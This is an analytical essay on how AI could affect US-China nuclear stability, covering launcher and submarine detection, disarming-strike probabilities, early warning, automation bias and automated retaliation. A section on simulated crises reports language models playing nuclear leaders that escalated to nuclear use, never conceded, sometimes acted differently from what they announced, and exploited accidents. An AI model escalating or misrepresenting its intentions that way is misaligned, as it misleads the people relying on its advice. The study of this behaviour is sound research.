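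Chang found that AI reduces the area where mobile launchers could be to between a tenth and a hundredth of its former size. In a hypothetical case where the launchers could be anywhere in 50,000 square kilometres and one warhead destroys any launcher within 50 square kilometres, the attacker would need 1,000 warheads without AI and between 10 and 100 with it.

Chang used public information about both sides' forces. Outsiders did not know whether China had 250 or 300 nuclear weapons, so he ran the simulation with high and low numbers to isolate the effect of AI. He also assumed that American software could sort the sensor data in time to act on it. This is plausible, but nobody has publicly shown it against a force that is trying to hide.

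The simulated strike succeeded when Chinese forces were at low to medium alert. In a real crisis, China would probably have time to raise its alert level. At the lowest level, the launchers are in their garrisons, so AI is hardly needed to find them. AI would probably make the most difference when China had dispersed only some of its launchers. China therefore has a reason to disperse its launchers early in a crisis, which American officials might mistake for preparation to attack. Chang expected nuclear tensions to increase, while noting that China had countermeasures available.

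The simulation describes an older and much smaller Chinese force. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table by Kristensen and colleagues, lists the present force as follows.

| Part of the force | Size in mid-2026 | Does an attacker have to search for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | 132 launchers | Yes, once they leave their garrisons |
| New desert silos | 320, not all loaded | No |
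| Older types of silo-based missile | 23 launchers | No |
| Missile submarines | 6, with 72 missiles | Only when they are at sea |
| Mobile DF-26 missiles, which cannot reach the US mainland | 300 launchers, about 100 warheads | Yes, once they leave their garrisons |
| Nuclear bombers | 20 | No, unless they leave their base |

More warheads have not necessarily made China's nuclear force much safer. CSIS recalculated the outcome of an American strike using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang published in 2020. It found that none of China's silos would survive a strike today, and that only two or three silo-based missiles would survive one in 2035. Very few mobile launchers would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. If American surveillance keeps improving, even a larger Chinese force on high alert in the 2030s would have at most 22 mobile launchers left, with fewer than 30 working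 warheads.

CSIS still considers such an attack very difficult. The United States would have to keep perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and it could not count on flying freely over China to look for launchers. Thirty 425-kiloton warheads, each nearly 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could also destroy many American cities.

### Why 95 percent is not enough

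A disarming strike has to succeed against almost every weapon, a much higher standard than usual in war. If China has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each independently with probability *p*, then on average 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
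| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of success against each launcher, complete success is extremely unlikely. Raising that chance to 99 percent makes complete success about 60 times as likely, but the attacker would still probably face retaliation. Against 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, the number China has today, the chance of complete success at 99 percent falls to about 27 percent.

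Every strike would rely on the same satellites, software and communications, so the outcomes would not be independent. Suppose that nine times out of ten everything works and the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. One time in ten, a shared fault, such as software that cannot recognize a type of decoy, cuts that probability to 0.59. The overall probability is still 0.95, and five launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 percent to about 33 percent. When the fault occurs, about 41 of the 100 launchers survive, whereas even 20 survivors would be extremely unlikely if the outcomes were independent.

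Shared failures make both a clean success and a catastrophe more likely. A reckless leader might prefer those odds to a near-certainty of losing a few cities, but a cautious one would recognize that nobody can rehearse the attack against the real Chinese force and that China could change its procedures the day before.

Missile defence changes the calculation even more. If the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.95 and then intercepts 90 percent of the surviving missiles, each carrying one warhead, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6 percent to 61 percent. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. Firing three at each incoming warhead would stop about 91 percent if the failures were independent, but there would be enough interceptors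 for only 14 warheads. That would be useless against China's whole force, but it could help against the few warheads that survived a first strike.

### Pimpale's argument about cheap engineering

MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, another MIT dissertation from June 2021, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Chang's. MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites and found that tracking mobile launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. China could defeat them with cheap countermeasures or ones it already had. MacDonald therefore thought such satellites were unlikely to upset strategic stability.

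Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks AI could make a disarming strike affordable. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) lists six requirements for such a strike. The attacker must stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that all but the last have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. The taboo might also weaken if more accurate missiles allowed smaller warheads, which could reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

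The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel what the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins the competition. Pimpale expects AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork for military hardware by the mid-2030s, and cut the hardware's cost about tenfold for whichever country leads. If interceptors cost $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, building a missile shield makes sense.

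The example assumes that the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, which is a larger drop than the forecast supports. A tenfold cut, to $1 million, would only make each interceptor as expensive as the missile it stops, and the defender would still need more than one per missile.

Pimpale's evidence, which comes from the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, doesn't easily support even a tenfold cut in costs. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and production 31 to 51 percent. If AI made the first two free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 percent, but Pimpale says the forecast doesn't depend on better robots.

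Pimpale's best answer is that much of the cost of purchased parts is also intellectual labour. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. This is a good point about parts that companies make in small numbers. But the plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and at that volume the design cost per interceptor would be small with or without AI. Most of the remaining cost would be for metal, fuel, assembly and launches.

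The argument also requires a long lead. Pimpale estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to build these systems after gaining a sufficient AI advantage, but the best Chinese models have been only about seven months behind the best American ones. With a lag that short, China's engineering would become cheaper long before the American systems were ready. Pimpale thinks the gap may widen once governments treat AI research as secret and strong models speed up the development of their successors, but is unsure which country would end up ahead.

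Pimpale's timetable for software may be too slow. Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s AI would handle tasks lasting several days. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, reported in November 2026 that public models could already succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Building and testing hardware is slower, and Pimpale acknowledges that experiments will limit progress however capable the AI becomes.

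If the tenfold saving did arrive, MacDonald's satellites would cost tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could afford, but the cheap countermeasures would remain. Pimpale concedes in the longer essay that a defender can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, and expects the attacker to overcome them by developing new methods faster. That is possible, but the attacker has to overcome all of them at once. Pimpale argues more convincingly that space-based missile defence could become affordable than that mobile launchers will be unable to hide.

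### Searching the ocean

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how AI might expose submarines. In its scenario, by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as it otherwise would. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, reaching a level otherwise expected around 2130. The last of twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be at the level otherwise expected fifty years after that submarine retired.

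This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues avoid forecasting dates. It shows how poorly submarines, which take decades to design, build and wear out, would cope with a sudden acceleration in undersea sensing. It gives no evidence that this acceleration will happen, or that a century of research would make the ocean transparent.

Physics is the main reason to doubt that AI can find submarines reliably. Pimpale reports that in some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Laser pulses from space might reveal even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods give only occasional sightings, so Pimpale would use underwater drones to follow a submarine once a satellite had found it.

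The number of drones needed to find a submarine depends heavily on how far away they can detect its sound. A submarine moving at a quiet five knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) could be anywhere within roughly 155,000 square kilometres a day after the last sighting. Covering that area would take about 2,000 drones if each can detect the submarine from five kilometres away, but close to 50,000 if the range is only one kilometre. AI can pick a faint sound out of background noise, which should extend the range, but it cannot recover a signal that the water has absorbed.

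Faster research would also help submarines. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the same sensors, autonomous vehicles and communications can protect them, and that geography and ocean conditions limit tracking. The hunters might still gain more from rapid progress, because a navy can replace a drone's software quickly but keeps a submarine's hull for decades.

Chinese missile submarines are in a much weaker position than American ones, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first of the current class were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian missile submarines, although newer ones are probably quieter. China usually has at most one or two at sea. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six of them in port, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. China would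 probably keep its submarines in protected waters near its coast during a war. Their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and can reach only its north-west from the Bohai Sea, which is further north.

China might benefit more than the United States from better ways to find submarines, since the American nuclear force depends more on submarines than China's does and has no mobile land-based missiles. China Brief describes proposals by Chinese analysts to send cheap underwater drones to the narrow passages through which missile submarines must travel. Other Chinese experts reply that China could not deploy enough drones to cover the necessary stretch of sea.

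### How AI could help the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI may do more for deception than for surveillance. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception*, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, that technologies of misdirection appeared to be winning. They describe a computer-generated picture that looks like a room but contains no identifiable objects. They suggest an army could use AI to create the same confusion on a battlefield by arranging decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that neither people nor software can make sense of the result.

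Geist later developed the idea into a book on nuclear deterrence. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book describes "fog-of-war machines" that combine faked images, false signals and radar deception. RAND's study of future warfare also discusses this idea. Geist also argues that no amount of data can remove the problem of reasoning under uncertainty, so a state can never be completely aware of an opponent's forces. If so, Lonergan writes, nuclear deterrence could hold.

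This argument is persuasive largely because of the survival calculation. An attacker must be right about more than 99 launchers in 100, so the defender only has to cause a few errors. If China deployed four convincing decoys for each of 100 launchers, the attacker would have to strike 500 objects instead of 100, or distinguish the launchers from the decoys almost perfectly.

Good decoys are hard to make. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph but give off the wrong heat and leave no tyre tracks. The side using decoys also has to guess which signs the opponent's software looks for. China could have decoys that work and not know it, because it cannot test them against secret American software. Deception might therefore protect China's missiles but do less for stability, because its leaders would still fear losing them.

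### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese military researchers worry about American AI. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for an article of 23 November 2026, which *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises. Many of the researchers expect AI to help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Jacob Stokes of CNAS told the newspaper that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

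The review is good evidence that the fear is widespread among specialists, but weaker evidence that Xi Jinping and his commanders share it, since researchers have professional reasons to emphasise the threats they study. The 90-second figure is the researchers' estimate of what the United States could do, and no American official has announced such a plan. As with drones, Chinese experts disagree about how serious the danger is.

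Some Chinese analysts link this fear directly to China's arms buildup. According to China Brief, a March 2025 publication from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies said that American use of AI in nuclear command raises the requirements for China's deterrent and will lead China to make its forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences. Li and Wu, scholars at Tsinghua University, similarly see China's nuclear modernisation as partly a response to American programmes for limiting damage in a nuclear war, including missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, and radar that detects moving vehicles. This is close to the evidence needed to support the near-term instability hypothesis, although it comes from analysts and not from the people who decide to build missiles.

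Fear of AI tracking could raise the risk of nuclear war even if the technology never works. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a RAND report's conclusion that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". The report added that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A country that expects to lose its ability to retaliate soon may feel pressure to use its weapons first, while one that has already lost it can only back down.

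The Cold War offers some evidence that beliefs matter more than capabilities. The US Navy trailed Soviet missile submarines most successfully during a calm period, apparently without alarming Soviet leaders. By contrast, China's leaders today may fear a capability that does not yet exist.

So far the fear seems to have affected what China builds more than how it behaves. China still stores nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles, which would be a strange choice for a government that expected a disarming strike at any moment. But Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Xi may keep them in storage because, after the corruption purges in the missile force, he does not trust officers with warheads in peacetime. No public evidence links any Chinese alert or crisis to American AI, or shows that the American lead in surveillance has won a concession from Beijing.

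### Whether China's countermeasures restore stability

China's most visible countermeasure, its 320 desert silos, does not rely on hiding. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker has to aim at each one separately, and they are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of them. Without knowing which, the United States would have to attack all 320, so the empty silos would serve as expensive decoys. Two warheads per silo would use 640 of the roughly 885 available if the United States kept half of its 1,770 deployed warheads for Russia.

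AI-assisted search does not weaken this defence because the silos' locations are already known. For the same reason, the silos are poor evidence that AI caused the buildup.

The mobile force is a more direct answer to better surveillance. China has been adding DF-31AG launchers to its older DF-31As. The DF-31AG drives better off-road, so it has more places to hide. Kristensen and colleagues report that missile units train to survive an attack, and that soldiers learn each other's jobs so that a driver, for example, can also launch a missile. China has dug underground complexes at two of the three silo fields, possibly to store warheads. Outsiders know least about decoys, which are meant to go unrecognized.

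China tested a submarine-launched missile over more than 7,200 kilometres in July 2026, and it has been equipping its submarines with a longer-range missile, the JL-3. Its next class of submarine, the Type 096, should be quieter, and some experts think it could match Russia's newest submarines, but the programme appears to be running late. Quieter submarines with missiles that could reach the whole United States from Chinese waters would probably do the most to secure China's second strike, because software cannot remove the physical limits on finding submarines underwater.

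Until then, the countermeasures make China's forces safer but lead to more arms building. The United States can respond to the silos by putting more warheads on its existing missiles, which no treaty now forbids, and to mobile launchers by adding satellites. China is also building the early-warning network it would need to launch on warning. Launching on warning would protect its silo-based missiles from a surprise attack, but a false alarm could trigger a launch.

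Crisis stability may therefore improve while arms-race stability worsens. If China comes to trust its larger force, it will have less reason to disperse or shoot early, even while both arsenals keep growing. But each new generation of sensors and software could undermine that trust. A decoy that fools this year's image classifier may not fool next year's, whereas a silo built in the 1960s stayed reasonably safe for more than a decade, until missiles became accurate enough to destroy it.

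## AI in crisis decisions and nuclear command

If China adopts launch on warning, its leaders will have only minutes to decide whether a reported attack is real, as American presidents have had since the 1960s. AI might help both governments recognise a false alarm, or it might lead them to decide too fast on bad information. Neither government has disclosed using modern AI to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way, so most of the evidence on these effects comes from Cold War accidents, experiments and simulated crises.

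### From sensor to leader

A nuclear warning goes through several steps before anyone launches a missile, and AI could play a part in each.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites spot the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missile | Separate launches from fires, reflected sunlight and test rockets |
| Assessment | Officers compare the sensors and judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Combine sensor data with intelligence about the other side's forces |
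| Options | Advisers tell the leader which responses are possible | Draft responses and predict the enemy's reaction |
| Transmission | The leader's order goes to missile, submarine and bomber crews, who check that it is genuine | Send the order around damaged links or, at the extreme, issue it without a leader |

Computers have done some of the work of nuclear command for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that a person has to activate the American system for sending launch orders, but the system then delivers them automatically. Errors are easier to catch early in the process, when a sceptical officer can reject a false detection. If a machine sends a launch order by mistake, there may be nobody left to question it.

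The time a leader has to decide is roughly

decision time = missile flight time − time to detect and assess − time to send the order and launch.

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take 8 minutes, and sending the order and launching take 7. The leader then has 15 minutes to decide. If AI halves the time for detection and assessment, the leader has 19 minutes, which might be enough to wait for data from another radar or to telephone the other capital.

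The same software can also shorten the time a leader has to decide. If the missile is launched from a nearby submarine and arrives in 12 minutes, the slower system cannot support launch on warning, because the process alone takes 15 minutes. The leader has to wait and retaliate later with whatever survives. The faster system makes it possible to launch before impact, but leaves the leader one minute to decide. AI therefore helps only if a government uses the saved minutes to think, rather than to plan launches that used to be impossible.

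Faster conventional war could have a similar effect. Horowitz argues that a state afraid of losing such a war within hours may adopt launch on warning or let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons without further permission.

### China's move towards launch on warning

China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retiate afterwards, so nobody in Beijing had to make a decision within minutes. According to China Brief, the Pentagon believes China is now building satellites and ground radars that would let it launch before the first warhead lands. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China listed "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it wants, according to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

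According to one report that Saalman cites, nuclear orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. This would be quick, but fewer people would have a chance to question an order.

Launch on warning is formally consistent with China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, since China would be responding to an attack. But if the warning were false, a launch would make China the first to use them, by mistake. China stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, which limits this danger for now because only missiles already fitted with warheads can be used within minutes. This safeguard weakens as China loads more silos with such missiles.

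Chinese experts mainly want AI in early warning because sensors produce more data than officers can read in a crisis. China Brief describes their hope that AI would screen the data, separate real warnings from false ones, and leave leaders more time. Some also expect it to suggest responses. Scholars at Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when governments distrust each other and have to guess at intentions.

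Some Chinese experts also worry about deception. An enemy that knew how an AI system weighs evidence could mislead it by choosing what to reveal and what to hide. Someone could also plant deepfakes (faked video or audio) of military leaders where an intelligence agency would find them. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, adds that neither side could tell how the other's AI had reached a decision or predict what it might do next. Another question in this literature is whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, so that one fault disables or misleads the whole command system.

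As with Chinese research on American surveillance, these writings are weak evidence of what China's missile force is actually doing.

### What the two governments have promised

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. Because the promise covers informing the decision, it extends to the assessment of warnings of an attack. But an officer who merely passes on a computer's conclusion is also in the loop, so the promise does not guarantee independent judgement.

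General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025 and said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The Trump administration did not issue a posture review in 2025, so Saalman considers it unclear whether the 2022 wording still applies, although the government had not explicitly withdrawn it.

China has said less about human control of nuclear weapons. In 2021 it told the United Nations that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, without specifying which ones. It accepted explicit wording on nuclear weapons in a joint statement with the United States in 2024, but its November 2025 white paper went back to "relevant weapons systems". Saalman treats the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift. The change may also mean little, since the white paper was about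 military AI in general.

The two countries' actual uses of AI are harder to compare. Saalman's American examples include planning and maintenance for B-52 bombers, modelling of the warhead stockpile, and planned access to OpenAI's models for up to 15,000 scientists at national laboratories. None of these involves deciding whether to launch. The Chinese examples relate more closely to early warning. A state-owned missile maker began work in 2015 on using deep learning to combine data from several radars, and an air force academy has reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. Much of the survey relies on press and industry reports, and it often lists systems that could benefit from AI without showing that they use it.

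The American promise on nuclear decisions does not cover conventional weapons. For those, the Pentagon requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it has resisted the stricter phrase "human control". An AI-guided conventional strike could therefore hit a Chinese DF-26 launcher carrying a nuclear missile without either government breaking its promise on nuclear decisions.

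### How warnings go wrong

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. The computer was primitive by today's standards, and the worry about AI is that he might have believed the same false warning from a better one.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it by giving some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. People without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events the aid did not flag and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz cites a wartime example from 2003, when American Patriot missile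 crews fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted their system's identification of them.

A more accurate warning system can be more dangerous if officers trust it more. Suppose an old system gives one false alarm a year and officers believe 1 percent of its false alarms. On average, they will believe one every 100 years. If a new system gives only one false alarm every ten years but officers believe 20 percent of them, they will believe one every 50 years.

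Data is another difficulty, because there is no set of recorded nuclear attacks from which software could learn. Developers have to simulate them, and a simulated attack looks the way its designers expect. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selected information that tended to confirm their existing fears, a problem that more computing power would not have corrected. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983.

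It is also hard to see why many AI systems reach their conclusions. Petrov could ask whether the reported attack made sense, but an officer who sees only "attack, 97 percent" cannot tell whether the number reflects five independent sensors or one software fault that affected them all. The figure may also be badly wrong in circumstances missing from the training data, and a real nuclear crisis would involve many such circumstances.

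Two fast systems can also escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. If American software classifies the dispersal of Chinese launchers as preparation to attack, it might recommend raising the alert level. Chinese software might then classify the American alert the same way. Ten rounds of this at an hour each may leave leaders time to call each other, but at a minute each, the crisis could be out of control before a president has joined the call. Stock markets had a similar failure in 2010, when automated trading systems briefly erased about a trillion dollars of value within minutes. No third party can suspend a war the way an exchange can suspend trading.

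### Trust that comes too early, then too late

Horowitz suggests that these dangers might grow and then decline, because people's trust in a technology rarely matches its quality. At first they often trust it too much, because they have heard impressive claims and seen few failures. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous for strategic stability, because armed forces may put unreliable software into early-warning systems or, believing their surveillance is perfect, take more risks in a crisis.

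Accidents and disappointments then produce a trust gap, in which people keep doubting the technology even as it improves. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although faster breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In nuclear warning, an officer who doubts software too much could ignore it when it has correctly identified a false alarm. Eventually experience and training bring trust into line with performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. Even then, slightly too little trust might help protect against automation bias.

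The near-term instability hypothesis requires a reason for the danger to pass, and one could be that warning crews learn how far to trust the software. But people learn this by seeing whether a system was right. Crews get that feedback on false alarms but never see a real nuclear attack, so they cannot learn whether the software would recognise one, or how it would behave while an enemy was jamming the sensors. Frequent updates would make this harder. If nuclear command followed the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, crews might have to adjust their trust several times a year.

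Horowitz acknowledges that not every technology goes through this cycle and that there is too little evidence to test how AI affects nuclear stability. Fast progress could shorten the dangerous period by making systems reliable sooner, while slow progress could keep armed forces from deploying them at all. The worst case is in between, when software is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious faults.

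In this account, a state's willingness to use risky AI in nuclear command depends more on its confidence in its second strike than on the software. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to risk using a fast but unreliable system. The United States is in that position because of its submarines. China's ability to retaliate is less secure, so AI that threatens to find its missiles could lead it to accept riskier AI in its own command system.

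Horowitz suggests that authoritarian leaders who distrust their officers may also like machines that carry out orders with no chance of disobedience. The argument has some force in China because Xi appears to distrust his missile officers, but keeping warheads in storage is a much safer way to deal with that distrust.

### Simulated crises between AI models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

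The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored using a tactical nuclear weapon as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions in words. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action at random with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
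|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, through accidents |

GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario set a deadline. Its highest action per game rose from a median of 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack). In one game, it held back for 18 turns while its position worsened, then ordered a broad nuclear campaign on turn 19. An accident turned that campaign into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have thought it too passive.

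No model made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from signals to actual use. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and some models treated their own accidents as an opportunity, reasoning that the rival would now think them unpredictable.

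The samples are small, and GPT-5.2's success rate with a deadline comes from only eight games. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. The instructions also encouraged conflict. Some scenarios included a warning that a state could lose its allies by backing down, and the briefing described one leader as unpredictable, which makes Gemini's erratic play less surprising. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

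Unlike Payne's games, an earlier wargame compared language models with human players. Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution and colleagues (2024) had more than 200 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait and gave language models the same scenario. The models agreed with the experts on many choices. But they were significantly more aggressive overall, according to Payne's summary of the study, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected them. Their answers also changed little whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

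Human players can be reckless too. In an earlier set of wargames that Schneider ran with other colleagues, some groups could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those groups launched a nuclear attack. The games are too different from Payne's for a direct comparison, but an AI adviser should be judged against how people behave under the same pressure.

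### What such games can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models are not really wargames. The purpose of a wargame is to learn how people think under pressure, and the discussion afterwards is often its most valuable part. Games between models produce data about models, so they cannot predict how Xi or an American president would act.

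Panda and Reddie also think the aggression comes from the published writing that language models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting a defeat or ending a nuclear war after a few explosions. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it. One test would be to train a model on more writing about restraint and run the same games again.

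Their criticism is right when the goal is to predict how people would behave. It matters less for a government considering an AI adviser, which needs to know the adviser's own tendencies. A model that never suggests a concession would give a president a misleading list of options, whatever the reason for the omission.

Neither Payne's games nor the Taiwan study tested a human leader with an AI adviser, the arrangement governments are most likely to use. The leader might reject aggressive advice or follow it because of automation bias. A better experiment would give many teams of officials the same crisis, provide half the teams with an AI adviser, and compare their decisions. Panda and Reddie see safer uses for language models in writing scenarios, helping players anticipate an opponent, and analysing records after a game.

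### Machines that guarantee retaliation

Some strategists want machines to do more than advise. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system to ensure it could retaliate after an attack destroyed its leadership. They wrote that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles were shortening the time available to respond, and that an enemy might be tempted to strike if it thought it could destroy the American command system before the United States could retaliate.

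The Soviet Union built something similar, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once an official had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion, such as radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed authority to launch to a duty officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

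An automatic retaliation system could in principle calm a crisis, because a leader who knows that retaliation will happen regardless has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is the best argument for automation, and it applies most to states whose command systems an enemy could easily destroy. It is weak for the United States, whose submarines can already retaliate. A false reading would be far more dangerous in a fully automatic system than in the Soviet Perimeter system, which still left the final decision to a person.

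Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation also makes threats more believable, as Lonergan suggests. British respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or aircraft. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would launch automatically.

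In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. The share of respondents who strongly opposed defying Russia rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. But automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, again found that automation made the threat more credible, but found no significant effect on willingness to defy the threat.

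The researchers then surveyed 117 British members of parliament, who put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not a computer was in charge. But the members were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated, perhaps because they were less sure what a machine would do. The effect was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

A leader could therefore gain a little bargaining power from automation, at least over legislators in a survey experiment. The scenario also told respondents that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which a real government might not be able to prove. The experiments give China or the United States little reason to let a computer make a launch decision.

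### The case for AI as a stabiliser

Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI in nuclear command assume that armed forces will behave foolishly. Military organisations want their weapons to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control. Leaders avoid commitments that would take a decision about escalation out of their hands. Tired or badly trained people also make mistakes, and an AI system that does not tire might catch some of those mistakes.

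Making a warning system less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes it more likely to miss a real attack. More sensors and better analysis can reduce both errors. AI could also search a state's own command system for weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

This case is convincing for detection and assessment if AI adds a check and the older warning systems keep working independently. Two systems with unrelated errors seldom confirm the same false alarm, just as a second sensor removes most false targets in the search for launchers. Most of the benefit disappears if the AI learns from the same radar data or if officers stop looking at the radar. The experiments on automation bias suggest that officers might well stop looking unless their training includes cases in which the machine is wrong.

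The evidence is much less favourable to AI that recommends responses. The models in Payne's games never conceded anything, and the Taiwan study found models more aggressive than experts. Newer models may do better, but a government would have to show that they do, including under deadlines. The case for letting a machine decide to launch is the weakest, especially for a state that can already retaliate.

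So far, how AI could destabilize nuclear command in the near term is better documented than any actual instability. No public evidence links AI advice to a nuclear alert or a US-China crisis, although some Chinese researchers already fear that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decisions to 90 seconds.

Being first in this area would give a country little advantage over its rival. If the United States developed software that reliably recognised false alarms, China would be safer too, because a mistaken American launch would be less likely. A country that rushed unreliable software into service would endanger both.

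## AI-enabled cyber operations in 2026

Better nuclear warning software would make both countries safer, but software that breaks into computer networks helps its owner at the other side's expense. Cyber operations are also the best publicly measured military use of AI, because developers and a British government institute regularly test new models. These tests measure what commercial models can do, but provide much less evidence of how either country's armed forces use them.

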